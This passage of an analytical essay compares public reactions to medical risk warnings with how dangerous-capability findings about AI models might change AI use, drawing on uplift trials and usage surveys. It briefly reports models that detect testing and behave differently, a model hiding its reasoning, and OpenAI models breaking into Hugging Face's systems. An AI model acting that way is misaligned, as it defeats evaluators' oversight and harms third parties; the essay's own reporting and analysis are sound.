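The warning very likely prevented more clots than it caused, as the committee wanted. Critics often pointed out, correctly, that a woman who becomes pregnant is more likely to get a clot than a woman on either pill. But at EMEA's rate, 30,000 pregnancies would cause about 18 clots. On the government's figures, 120,000 women would avoid the same number by taking an older pill instead of a newer one for a year, and far more women than that probably switched. The warning also led to thousands of pregnancies that women had been trying to avoid, a harm that a count of clots leaves out.

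### Antidepressants for young people

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cautioned that antidepressants might make some children and adolescents suicidal. It ordered a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, in October 2004 and extended the warning to young adults in 2007. The evidence came from short trials in which suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as common on the drug as on placebo, according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*.

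That is almost the same relative risk as in the pill case, but the absolute increase was much larger. About 4% of young patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none of them killed themselves. Two extra cases in 100 is more than 130 times the increase in the pill case, and the trials lasted only weeks, while the pill figure covers a year. Suicidal thoughts and blood clots are not directly comparable harms, but a parent who took "twice the risk" seriously here had much better grounds than a woman who did so in 1995.

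The FDA wanted doctors to watch patients more closely at the start of treatment. *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence on whether they did. Of 34 studies, 11 met its standards for research design, and the only one of these that measured monitoring found no increase. Several found less treatment and fewer diagnoses of depression, followed by more suicides and more poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024) quotes Soumerai and his co-authors as suggesting that the warnings had the effect of "frightening both physicians and youth".

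Other researchers reject this account. In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) argue that the trials justified the warning. They also criticise a study that found no added risk from fluoxetine (Prozac), because its measure of suicidality was probably invalid. The Australian paper singles out an earlier study by Gibbons and colleagues, which linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. That study compared totals for whole populations, which cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without medication. Many other things that affect suicide also change from year to year.

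*The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* argues that the warning may do more harm than good and describes two patients who refused antidepressants, possibly putting themselves at greater risk. Two cases can show that such refusals happen, but not how often, or what would have happened with treatment. Wayne Goodman, who chaired the FDA committee behind the warning, sides with its defenders, but he and Storch acknowledge in *Duty to Warn* (2020) that the data those defenders rely on are also mostly correlational.

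The pill case is easier to judge because conceptions are common and have a fairly exact date, so a jump in one winter stands out. Suicides are rare, and their causes build up over years. The FDA also issued several warnings over four years to the whole country, which left no unwarned group for comparison. There is fairly good evidence that treatment fell, but the claim that this caused suicide attempts, though plausible, is unproven.

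### The vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021 several European governments stopped giving the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine after reports of a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. In April, US regulators recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for a similar reason. Later investigation supported a link between both vaccines and clotting. Many countries resumed vaccination, some only for older people, for whom Covid was far more dangerous.

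These pauses are a poor test of the fear effect, though people often cite them as one. While a pause lasts, nobody can have the vaccine, so use falls whether or not anyone is afraid. Afterwards, many people in rich countries could choose another vaccine. Someone who turned down AstraZeneca and had Pfizer's the next week lost almost no protection, much like a woman who changed pills without a gap. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to compare people who were due to get the paused vaccine with similar people who were due to get a different one, and count how many in each group were still unvaccinated months later.

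*Deliberation, context, emotion and trust* reports interviews with German adults. News about side effects easily unsettled them, but strong trust could outweigh the bad feeling. We can't tell from interviews how many people acted on their unease or their trust.

### When alarm makes people less careful

In Furno's model, fear always makes people more cautious, but an online experiment from the first weeks of the pandemic suggests it can make them less cautious.

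Between 26 and 29 March 2020, researchers surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They told one group that a person with Covid typically infects two others, and another group that the number is five. Both figures came from real studies. Participants' initial guesses were far too high, averaging 28. Afterwards, the average guess was 21 in the group told two and 26 in the group told five.

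The researchers used this difference to estimate how the beliefs affected people's intentions. For each additional person that participants thought a patient would infect, they became about half a percentage point less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk, and about a quarter of a point less likely to say they would wash their hands often. The researchers call this a "fatalism effect".

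Their explanation is that a precaution seems pointless to someone who expects to catch the disease anyway. Suppose a man thinks he has a 10% chance of infection even if he stays at home, and that seeing friends carries a separate 50% chance. Staying at home lowers his total risk by 45 points, from 55% to 10%. If he then hears that the disease is much more infectious, he might raise his estimates to 80% for staying at home and 90% for seeing friends. Staying at home would then lower his total risk by only 18 points, from 98% to 80%, and he may decide to see his friends.

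The effect was small. The two groups' average beliefs differed by five, so the choice of message changed the answer about high-risk people by roughly 2.5 percentage points. There was no clear effect on willingness to work from home. Participants also reported intentions, not actions, and Goolsbee and Syverson found that Americans visited shops less that same spring where more people were dying. Fatalism probably matters only among people who think the danger is nearly unavoidable. In the researchers' simplest case, it can arise only if a person thinks normal socialising carries at least a 75% chance of infection. Many participants may have thought so, given how infectious they believed the disease was.

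Alarm can therefore make people protect themselves less, either because they think the protection is dangerous, as the women who stopped taking the pill did, or because they think it won't work, as the fatalists did.

### Does openness cost trust?

If true warnings can do this much damage, an authority might be tempted to say less. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested the effect of saying less in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, and others read open descriptions of its good or bad features. The experiments included more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, and the researchers set their hypotheses and methods in advance, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

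In these experiments, openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it also raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust. The researchers argue that authorities will need that trust for the next vaccination campaign or health crisis. This is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it, because they recorded survey answers and did not follow people to a later campaign.

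Stedtnitz and colleagues came closer to testing the longer term. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 people figures for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical Covid vaccine. Some saw a single number and others a range that showed how uncertain the number was. The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. Participants then learned that the results were worse than expected, though still within the range. Confidence fell less among those who had seen the range.

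The two results are consistent if people mind drawbacks more than uncertainty. Petersen's participants learned that a vaccine had bad features, which is a reason to refuse it. Adding a range to a favorable estimate shows people that it is uncertain, but the estimate is still favorable.

Some survey evidence suggests that saying too little also puts people off. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed messages they could not understand, and 61% felt important information was missing. But they may have been looking for a respectable reason for doubts they already had.

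### Why use fell in some cases and not in others

Whether a warning left people unprotected depended largely on how easily they could switch to something else. A woman could stop taking the pill on her own that evening, but she needed a doctor to get a different one, and the doctor might not yet have opened the letter. Most women who reached a doctor switched to an older pill that worked just as well. Depressed teenagers who feared antidepressants had no equally simple substitute, because the FDA's warning covered the whole class.

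A brief drop in use can have lasting consequences. Overall pill prescribing was close to normal within six months, but women who had conceived in the meantime still had to decide whether to continue their pregnancies. Use of the newer pills had not recovered by then, and the warning gave women little reason to go back to them. The effects of an earlier scare in the Netherlands lasted longer. The Independent reported that abortions there rose by 22% after a 1977 warning, and that contraceptive use and the abortion rate took five years to return to their old levels.

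The abortion rate in England and Wales never returned to its level before the warning. Department of Health's *Abortion Statistics, England and Wales* (2010) shows a rate below 15 per 1,000 women just before the warning, 17.2 in 1998 and 18.6 in 2007. Furedi had predicted that rates would stay high until women trusted the pill again. But the number of women on the pill had barely changed six months after the scare, so the scare is unlikely to be why the rate was still climbing twelve years later. Other influences on contraception and abortion must account for most of that rise.

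A comparison between two pills frightened women in 1995, but many of them chose that week between taking a pill and taking none. To make that choice, they needed to know how likely they were to become pregnant if they stopped. The antidepressant trials had a similar gap. They compared the drug with a placebo over a few weeks, while a family deciding whether to refuse treatment also had to consider what untreated depression might do over the following year.

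## Which parts of the epidemic model hold for AI?

The fear effect in Furno's model depends on people becoming safer when they give something up. Someone who stays at home during an epidemic is less likely to catch the disease, and a woman who gave up the pill in October 1995 no longer risked a clot from it, though she may have taken on other risks. For some of the dangers that AI developers test for, giving up AI doesn't make a person safer. Other parts of the model carry over better.

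| Epidemic model | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | A model with a dangerous ability | Partly: infections spread by contact and end, and abilities do neither |
| Lethality | Chance of serious harm once the ability exists | Well as an idea, but nobody can measure it directly |
| Exposure | Chance that the ability exists and can reach people | Fairly well, but one person's caution rarely changes it |
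| Detected cases | Published results that show a dangerous ability | Poorly: there are few, and each is a judgement about a whole model |
| Isolation | Safeguards, restricted access, repairs to weak systems | Well, unless anyone can download the model |
| Labour supply | Beneficial adoption | Poorly for misuse, better where a model may harm its own user |
| Testing authority | Usually the developer, sometimes a government or outside group | Poorly: the developer sells what it tests |

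Isolation has the closest counterpart in AI. In Furno's simulations, testing helps the economy if isolation then shrinks the epidemic, and experts expect AI safeguards to reduce risk in a similar way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models off public download sites and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, which are opinions about a situation nobody has yet observed, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of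 the added risk.

Infection fits AI less well, because people recover from it. Once a developer lets the public download a model, nobody can recall the copies, and they keep their abilities indefinitely. The closest match among the diseases Furno models is the variant with longer infections, which he calls "never-ending".

### What a test result changes

Furno multiplies perceived lethality by perceived exposure. The AI version is:

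perceived AI risk = chance of serious harm if a dangerous ability exists × chance that it exists and can reach people

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could break into well-protected systems raised the second factor. News of strong safeguards lowers the second factor, because safeguards may keep the ability from people who would misuse it. A finding that an ability gives people little practical help lowers the first factor.

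The best example of a finding about practical help comes from a biology trial. One of its organisers recalls in an article for METR (2026) that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants received laboratory safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no biology teaching.

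The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together they imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains.

The models may still have helped. People with AI did better at growing cells, by 69% to 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a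 one in three chance of detecting it.

The result slightly lowered the risk that specialists perceived. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, the median estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When they were asked to imagine a repeat in which AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate was 0.7%.

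Bad test results may raise specialists' risk estimates less than the specialists expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert said the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute then found that o3 had already reached that level by April 2025. Yet when Parry and colleagues questioned their own panel later that year, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels and the wording differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

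The reassurance from the Hong trial may also be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials and only 12 as succeeding, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main obstacle. But only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit, which would raise the first factor again. On biology tasks done entirely at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners were already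 about four times as accurate with AI as without it.

In the epidemic model, the two factors partly offset each other because both depend on the count of detected cases, but nothing links them for AI. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a critical ability, readers had reason to think the danger was more likely to exist, but they learned nothing about how often such an ability leads to harm. Finding that out requires a separate study like Hong's.

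### Giving up a chatbot does not stop a weapon

Suppose a teacher reads that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon, and she stops using it to plan lessons. She loses a useful tool, but her chance of dying in an attack stays the same because an attacker can still use the chatbot.

Furno assumes that people cut back on going out to protect themselves. In his basic model, however, staying at home makes a person no safer, because every uninfected person has the same chance of infection, which depends on how much the whole population mixes. His rule for how people cut back is still reasonable for an epidemic because real people are safer at home, but that reason doesn't apply to AI misuse.

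The risk to any one person is also small on current estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a future AI that could guide a lone attacker through both the laboratory work and the planning. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, expected deaths from such attacks would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In a population of eight billion, 14,000 deaths a year is a risk of about five in a billion per person per day. The perceived risk in the earlier example of a city in an epidemic was 0.00003 a day, about 6,000 times as high. If people reacted to the AI risk as Furno's agents react to a disease, they would cut their use of AI by about 0.002%, even at his higher elasticity of 5,000.

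Few people think about catastrophes in terms of average deaths per day, and many dread a rare disaster far more than a familiar danger, so their alarm could be much greater than this calculation implies. But deleting an AI app would not make them any safer from a biological attack.

Avoiding AI may even increase a small firm's danger from cyberattacks. Criminals can use AI whether or not the firm does, and a model that is good at finding flaws might help the firm repair its own software.

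Some people may still give up AI in protest, or because it now seems sinister to them. We can't use Furno's formula to estimate how strong those motives are, because it describes people who are afraid of dying.

### A dangerous model may be a better product

A positive disease test has no appeal to offset the fear, because nobody wants the disease, but a positive dangerous-capability test describes something that people pay for. The METR article notes that a model's scores in different fields tend to rise together, so a model that does unusually well on virology questions is probably also good at ordinary biology. The overlap is even closer in security, because attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may worry a hospital's patients and also impress the people who protect the hospital's network.

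Some readers suspect that the warnings are meant to promote AI. In September 2026 the public-health writer Katelyn Jetelina discussed a week of frightening claims about AI in a newsletter article, reposted as Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She asked whether the claims were a ploy to make AI look powerful before a company sold shares to the public, and thought the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". Her question shows that a warning can sound like an advertisement, but not that warnings increase sales.

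Safeguards limit the attraction, since ordinary customers get only the general competence that tends to come with the dangerous ability, not the ability itself. That may be enough for a programmer who needs a stronger model, but someone who uses AI to draft birthday messages gains little from it. In Furno's formula, a higher perceived risk can only reduce activity. An AI version would need another term that increases use as people come to see the model as more capable. Overall use could then rise or fall, and the effect might differ between groups of users.

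### Nothing corrects the first impression

During an epidemic, new cases and deaths are reported every day, so people who start with the wrong idea of the disease can gradually correct it. If we applied Furno's measure of lethality literally to epidemics made with AI, we would divide the number of deaths so far by the number of models able to help make one, and get zero. People clearly don't think the danger is zero, so they must be judging it by something else.

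Specialists rely on judgement to estimate the risk of an attack. Righetti breaks a lone attack into stages, which include how many people have the skill, how many of them would try in a given year and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Such attacks are so rare that he has to estimate the numbers from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of event and expert opinion. In his scenario with AI coaching, he puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Forecasts for 2028 in Parry's first survey varied even more, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

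A long period without an epidemic would be weak evidence about the true risk. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an epidemic. If it is 0.15%, Righetti's estimate without the AI coaching, the chance is 98.5%. Ten quiet years are almost as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, so they would give people little reason to become less afraid.

Experiments can partly replace the missing counts, but they are slow. According to METR, the Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Covid figures, though imperfect, described the disease circulating that month.

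Cyberattacks happen often enough for someone to count them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers and security teams build a shared database linking misuse of AI to actual malicious activity. Over time, the database could show how often a dangerous ability leads to harm, much as case counts do for a disease. Until one exists, early alarm or complacency about AI may last longer than it would in an epidemic.

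### Tests look for the worst case

When doctors tested only severely ill patients, Covid looked deadlier than it was. Dangerous-capability tests are selective in a similar way, because developers look for the most harmful thing the model can do with its safeguards off. A reader who assumes the results describe ordinary use of the product will overestimate the danger.

Wider testing corrects this bias in an epidemic, but running more dangerous-capability tests on AI doesn't, because each new test is also designed to find the worst case. Trials with ordinary people do more to correct it, as Hong's did for biology. Aguirre and colleagues ran one for cyberattacks, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. They gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges and gave AI tools to half of the participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI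 raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but most of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. The AI also refused at least one request from half of the participants who had it, an obstacle that is absent from tests run without safeguards.

These trials have their own weakness as measures of danger, because they report averages. The average matters for a disease's lethality, but the danger from misuse comes from the few most skilled or determined people, and one of them is enough to cause harm. Five of Hong's novices completed the core tasks with only the internet, and 6.6% of a large population is a lot of people. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so completing them is still a long way from making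 a weapon.

Tests can also miss dangers. Forty per cent of Hong's AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and METR's article suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Early Covid testing mostly inflated estimates of lethality, but a published AI result might overstate the risk from the typical user while understating the risk from the most dangerous one.

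### The tester usually sells the product

In Furno's model, the government pays for the extra tests and nobody earns money from the disease. By contrast, an AI developer generally chooses the test, the threshold and the wording, and has a commercial interest in how people react. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often control key information. Readers therefore have to judge the company as well as the result.

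Furno's agents always believe the figures. A reader of a company's report on its AI model may dismiss a warning as marketing, as Jetelina considered doing, and may dismiss a reassurance because the company wants to sell the model. If many people do both, published results will change perceived risk less than case counts do, even when the results are accurate.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the AI companies. The research organisation RAND ran the hacking trial for a government institute, and the nonprofit Active Site ran the Hong trial. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the Hong trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. People who distrust the companies have better reason to believe results like these, provided they hear about them.

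### When avoiding a model does protect the user

Misuse findings concern what a person could do to others with a model, such as make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Other findings concern a model's conduct toward its own users. It may mislead them, leak their data or act wrongly with accounts they have connected to it. The International AI Safety Report similarly separates malicious use from malfunction, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

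The epidemic model holds for findings about how an AI behaves toward its users, who can lower their own risk by using it less. Suppose someone gives an assistant access to her email and asks it to do 200 tasks a month, and that one task in 10,000 sends private information to the wrong person. Her chance of a leak is about 2% a month. If she cuts down to 20 tasks, it falls to 0.2%, and if she stops, it falls to zero. Using the assistant less would not change her risk from a biological weapon made by a stranger.

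Medical advice is another example. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study of chatbots in this role. A person who learns that a chatbot gives unreliable advice about symptoms can protect himself by calling a doctor. Whether he is better off depends on whether he calls one and how good the chatbot's advice would have been.

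People can also learn how reliable an AI is by using it. Someone who reads about a faulty assistant can check its work for a month and see how many mistakes it makes, and an employer can check thousands of tasks. Neither can assess the risk of an epidemic in a similar way.

The amount of beneficial adoption lost after a conduct finding depends on the alternatives, as it did with the pill. If one company's assistant leaks data, customers can switch to another, and most of the useful activity continues. They can also keep using the same assistant for low-risk work and disconnect it from their bank. If researchers found the same fault in every leading model, users would have no easy substitute, just as teenagers who feared antidepressants had none.

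People may not keep the two kinds of finding apart. A customer who reads that a model can break into computers may wonder whether it will break into hers. Android Central reported Astra's hacking and its ability to hide its reasoning in the same article. Some incidents don't fit either group. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the victim was another company, but anyone who had given a similar model access to their own systems had reason to take notice. A misuse finding could therefore reduce personal use by making people doubt how the model will behave toward them.

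### What the comparison predicts

If people give things up mainly to protect themselves, findings about misuse should have little effect on how much individuals use AI. A bioweapons result might frighten many people but lead few to cancel a subscription, and some customers may want the model more because it seems more capable. Findings about how a model treats its users should have stronger effects, especially on risky uses such as giving it control of accounts. Some of the lost use should then shift to rival models.

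These predictions would be wrong if personal use fell as much after a bioweapons finding as after a comparable story about leaked data. In that case, self-protection could not be the main reason for the drop, and a general dread of AI would explain it better.

Misuse findings may have larger effects through institutions. One person can't reduce the risk of an AI-made weapon by giving up AI, but voters can by persuading a government to restrict the most capable models for everyone. Someone might therefore keep using a chatbot at work while supporting strict limits on it. An employer worried about liability or clients' opinions may ban a tool, and then its whole staff stop using it at work, including those who were never afraid of it. Regulators can act on a test result even if the public hasn't heard of it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from more than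 100 participants at a conference on AI safety, describes thresholds that trigger specific action when a model crosses them, and gives substantial help with cyberattacks as an example of a risk that might be unacceptable.

Developers' precautions can also reduce useful activity. In the hacking trial, 40% of the participants who met refusals had to follow up at least three times, which took extra time. A scientist with a legitimate question may run into the same filters. This loss resembles the work that Furno's infected agents miss in isolation. It comes from containment and would occur even if nobody had become more afraid.

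## Do people who learn of AI's dangers use it less?

More Americans are using AI, although more of them expect it to harm society than to help it. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American survey organisation, questioned 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024. Yet 40% thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. The true rise in chatbot use may be larger than 16 points because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would count someone who tried one once and gave up, while in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one.

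Use at work has also grown. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's figures for August 2025, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives those for August 2026. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the totals for all US businesses.

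| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots (Pew) | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 23% | 32% |
| Employees who use it daily (Gallup) | 10% | 16% |
| Businesses that used it in the past two weeks (Census) | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |

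The Census series goes back further, but its wording has changed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that AI use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, while the Bureau asked only about producing goods and services. The figure then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about any business function, so the jump is not evidence of growth. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that on 19 October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to start asking firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Between those two changes, while the wording stayed the same, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

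The reported level of AI use also depends heavily on who answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms were using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A trend within one survey that keeps the same wording is a much better guide to changes in use than a comparison between surveys.

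At the same time, the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete has risen seven percentage points in a year, to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

### Why rising use does not rule out a fear effect

These figures don't rule out a fear effect, because use could have risen faster without the worry. Suppose that better products alone would have taken chatbot use from 33% to 55%, and that worry held it back by six points. Pew would still have recorded a rise to 49%.

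A fall in activity was easier for Furno to measure in epidemics, because an economy has a fairly stable normal level of work to compare against. AI use has no such baseline, since the products keep improving and people are still finding out what they can do with them.

Comparing groups of people doesn't solve the problem either. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group in Pew's survey, where 48% of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. They are also the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, compared with 23% of people aged 65 or over. Worry presumably doesn't make young people use chatbots. They differ from older people in many other ways, such as how readily they take up new technology.

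Using AI can also cause worry. An accountant who watches a chatbot do her morning's work in a minute has good reason both to keep using it and to fear for her job. If enough people are in her position, worry and use will rise together, even if worry by itself discourages use.

The trends show that any fear effect in the United States has been too weak to outweigh AI's growing appeal.

### Who stays away, and why

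About half of American adults never use a chatbot. Pew asked them about five possible reasons, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report the results in *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026). Sixty per cent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited concern about what would happen to their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Fewer cited not knowing how to use a chatbot (29%) or thinking others would judge them (3%). Only 5% of non-users said they were very or extremely likely to start within a year.

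Pew's list did not include fear of catastrophe or fear for jobs, so the survey can't show how many non-users stayed away for either reason. Someone who avoids chatbots because she thinks AI may end in disaster might have ticked "not interested" as the closest answer.

Loss of privacy and inaccurate answers are dangers to the user, and the comparison with epidemics suggests that such dangers should matter most for personal use. But non-users can give a worry as their reason even when many users share it. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, at least 20% of adults hold that view and use them anyway, which is about two fifths of users. Non-users may feel the worry more strongly, or they may see less benefit in using chatbots.

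Gallup asked a similar question about work and got a wider range of answers. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections to it or concerns about privacy and security. Some feared being replaced, and others felt unprepared. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the most common reason among employees who have AI tools but don't use them is that they prefer to keep working the way they do now (46%). "Ethical objections" is the answer most likely to include fear of catastrophe, but it could just as well mean objections to job losses or to how companies gather training data.

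People often don't use AI because the tools don't suit their job. In organisations that provide AI, 67% of leaders use it at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes this gap largely to how well the tools fit each role, since leaders do more of their work at a desk.

Professionals who answer for their decisions have further reasons to be wary of AI. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied people who did. Interviewees mentioned invented facts, mistakes that are hard to trace or explain, and questions about who would be liable. A legal specialist complained that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Another said it had become "a little shameful" to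 use ChatGPT for legal work. Interviewees in every field also said that people grew more positive as they got used to the tools. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons is, and Yu and Talwalkar deliberately sought people with experience of AI.

There is therefore good evidence that people cite lack of interest and concerns about privacy and accuracy as reasons for not using AI, and some evidence that they cite fear for jobs. There is almost no evidence that they cite fear of catastrophe, but mainly because the surveys didn't cover it.

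### Do people who see more risk intend to use AI less?

People who learn of AI's dangers do use it less, but use is more strongly linked to perceived benefit. In September 2025, Beets, Jansen and colleagues asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and asking a chatbot about it (*LLMs for health*, 2026). Participants rated ten risks (such as a leak of private information), a list of benefits, and their willingness to use the chatbot, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

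People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on intention to use the chatbot, while the same difference in perceived benefit went with a score 0.51 standard deviations higher. In the original units, people who rated the risks 0.6 points higher were about 0.15 points less willing to use it. The estimate for risk stayed at 0.14 when the researchers adjusted for perceived benefit, age, education, trust in institutions, past use and other characteristics.

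Beets and colleagues suggest that risks count for less because some don't affect the user directly, or because users haven't experienced them yet. Both explanations would apply more strongly to a biological weapon than to bad advice about anaemia.

The study was an experiment, but it did not randomly vary risk. The researchers randomly assigned people to physical or psychological conditions, which made little difference to the answers. Perceived risk was whatever each person already believed. People who dislike chatbots for an unrelated reason may rate the risks as high and also say they wouldn't use one, which would produce the same correlation even if perceived risk had no influence on them.

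Even if the whole correlation is causal, a news story would have to raise perceived risk by a full standard deviation to reduce willingness to use AI by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. A story that raised perceived benefit by the same amount would increase willingness by about half a point, so a finding that raised both could easily increase intended use.

The student study supports two answers, depending on what one compares. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 people, nearly all of them students and most at one private American university. Respondents rated ten uses of AI for risk and for their own willingness to adopt them. Drones that respond automatically to threats had the highest risk score (3.45 out of 5) and the lowest willingness (2.95). Software that adapts lessons to each learner scored 2.43 for risk and 3.86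 for willingness. Across the ten uses, the correlation between average risk and average willingness is about −0.96, close to a perfect inverse relationship.

But that line compares different uses of AI, and a drone differs from a learning app in far more than its risk. It can't show that a student who became more worried about the same app would stop using it. A comparison of students suggests the opposite, since those in computer science and data science were both more concerned about named risks and more willing to adopt AI than students of other subjects.

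Misuse is the listed risk closest to a dangerous-capability finding, and it caused the most concern of all 12, with an average score of 4.01. Computer science students gave it 4.33, and students outside computing and data science gave it 3.30. So the students most worried about misuse belonged to one of the groups keener on AI. This is reasonable evidence that the same people can be both worried about misuse and keen on AI. It is only weak evidence that the worry doesn't reduce AI use, because the study included just 23 people from other subjects and training in AI could easily produce both the worry and the enthusiasm.

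Yu and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. Stated intentions also may not match behaviour, because people give up nothing by saying no on a questionnaire. The Dutch participants had listed the benefits and risks of health chatbots just before reading the scenarios, so the risks were fresh in their minds. Someone who wakes at two in the morning with a strange rash, six hours before the doctor's surgery opens, may behave quite differently.

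### What happens when researchers choose what people read

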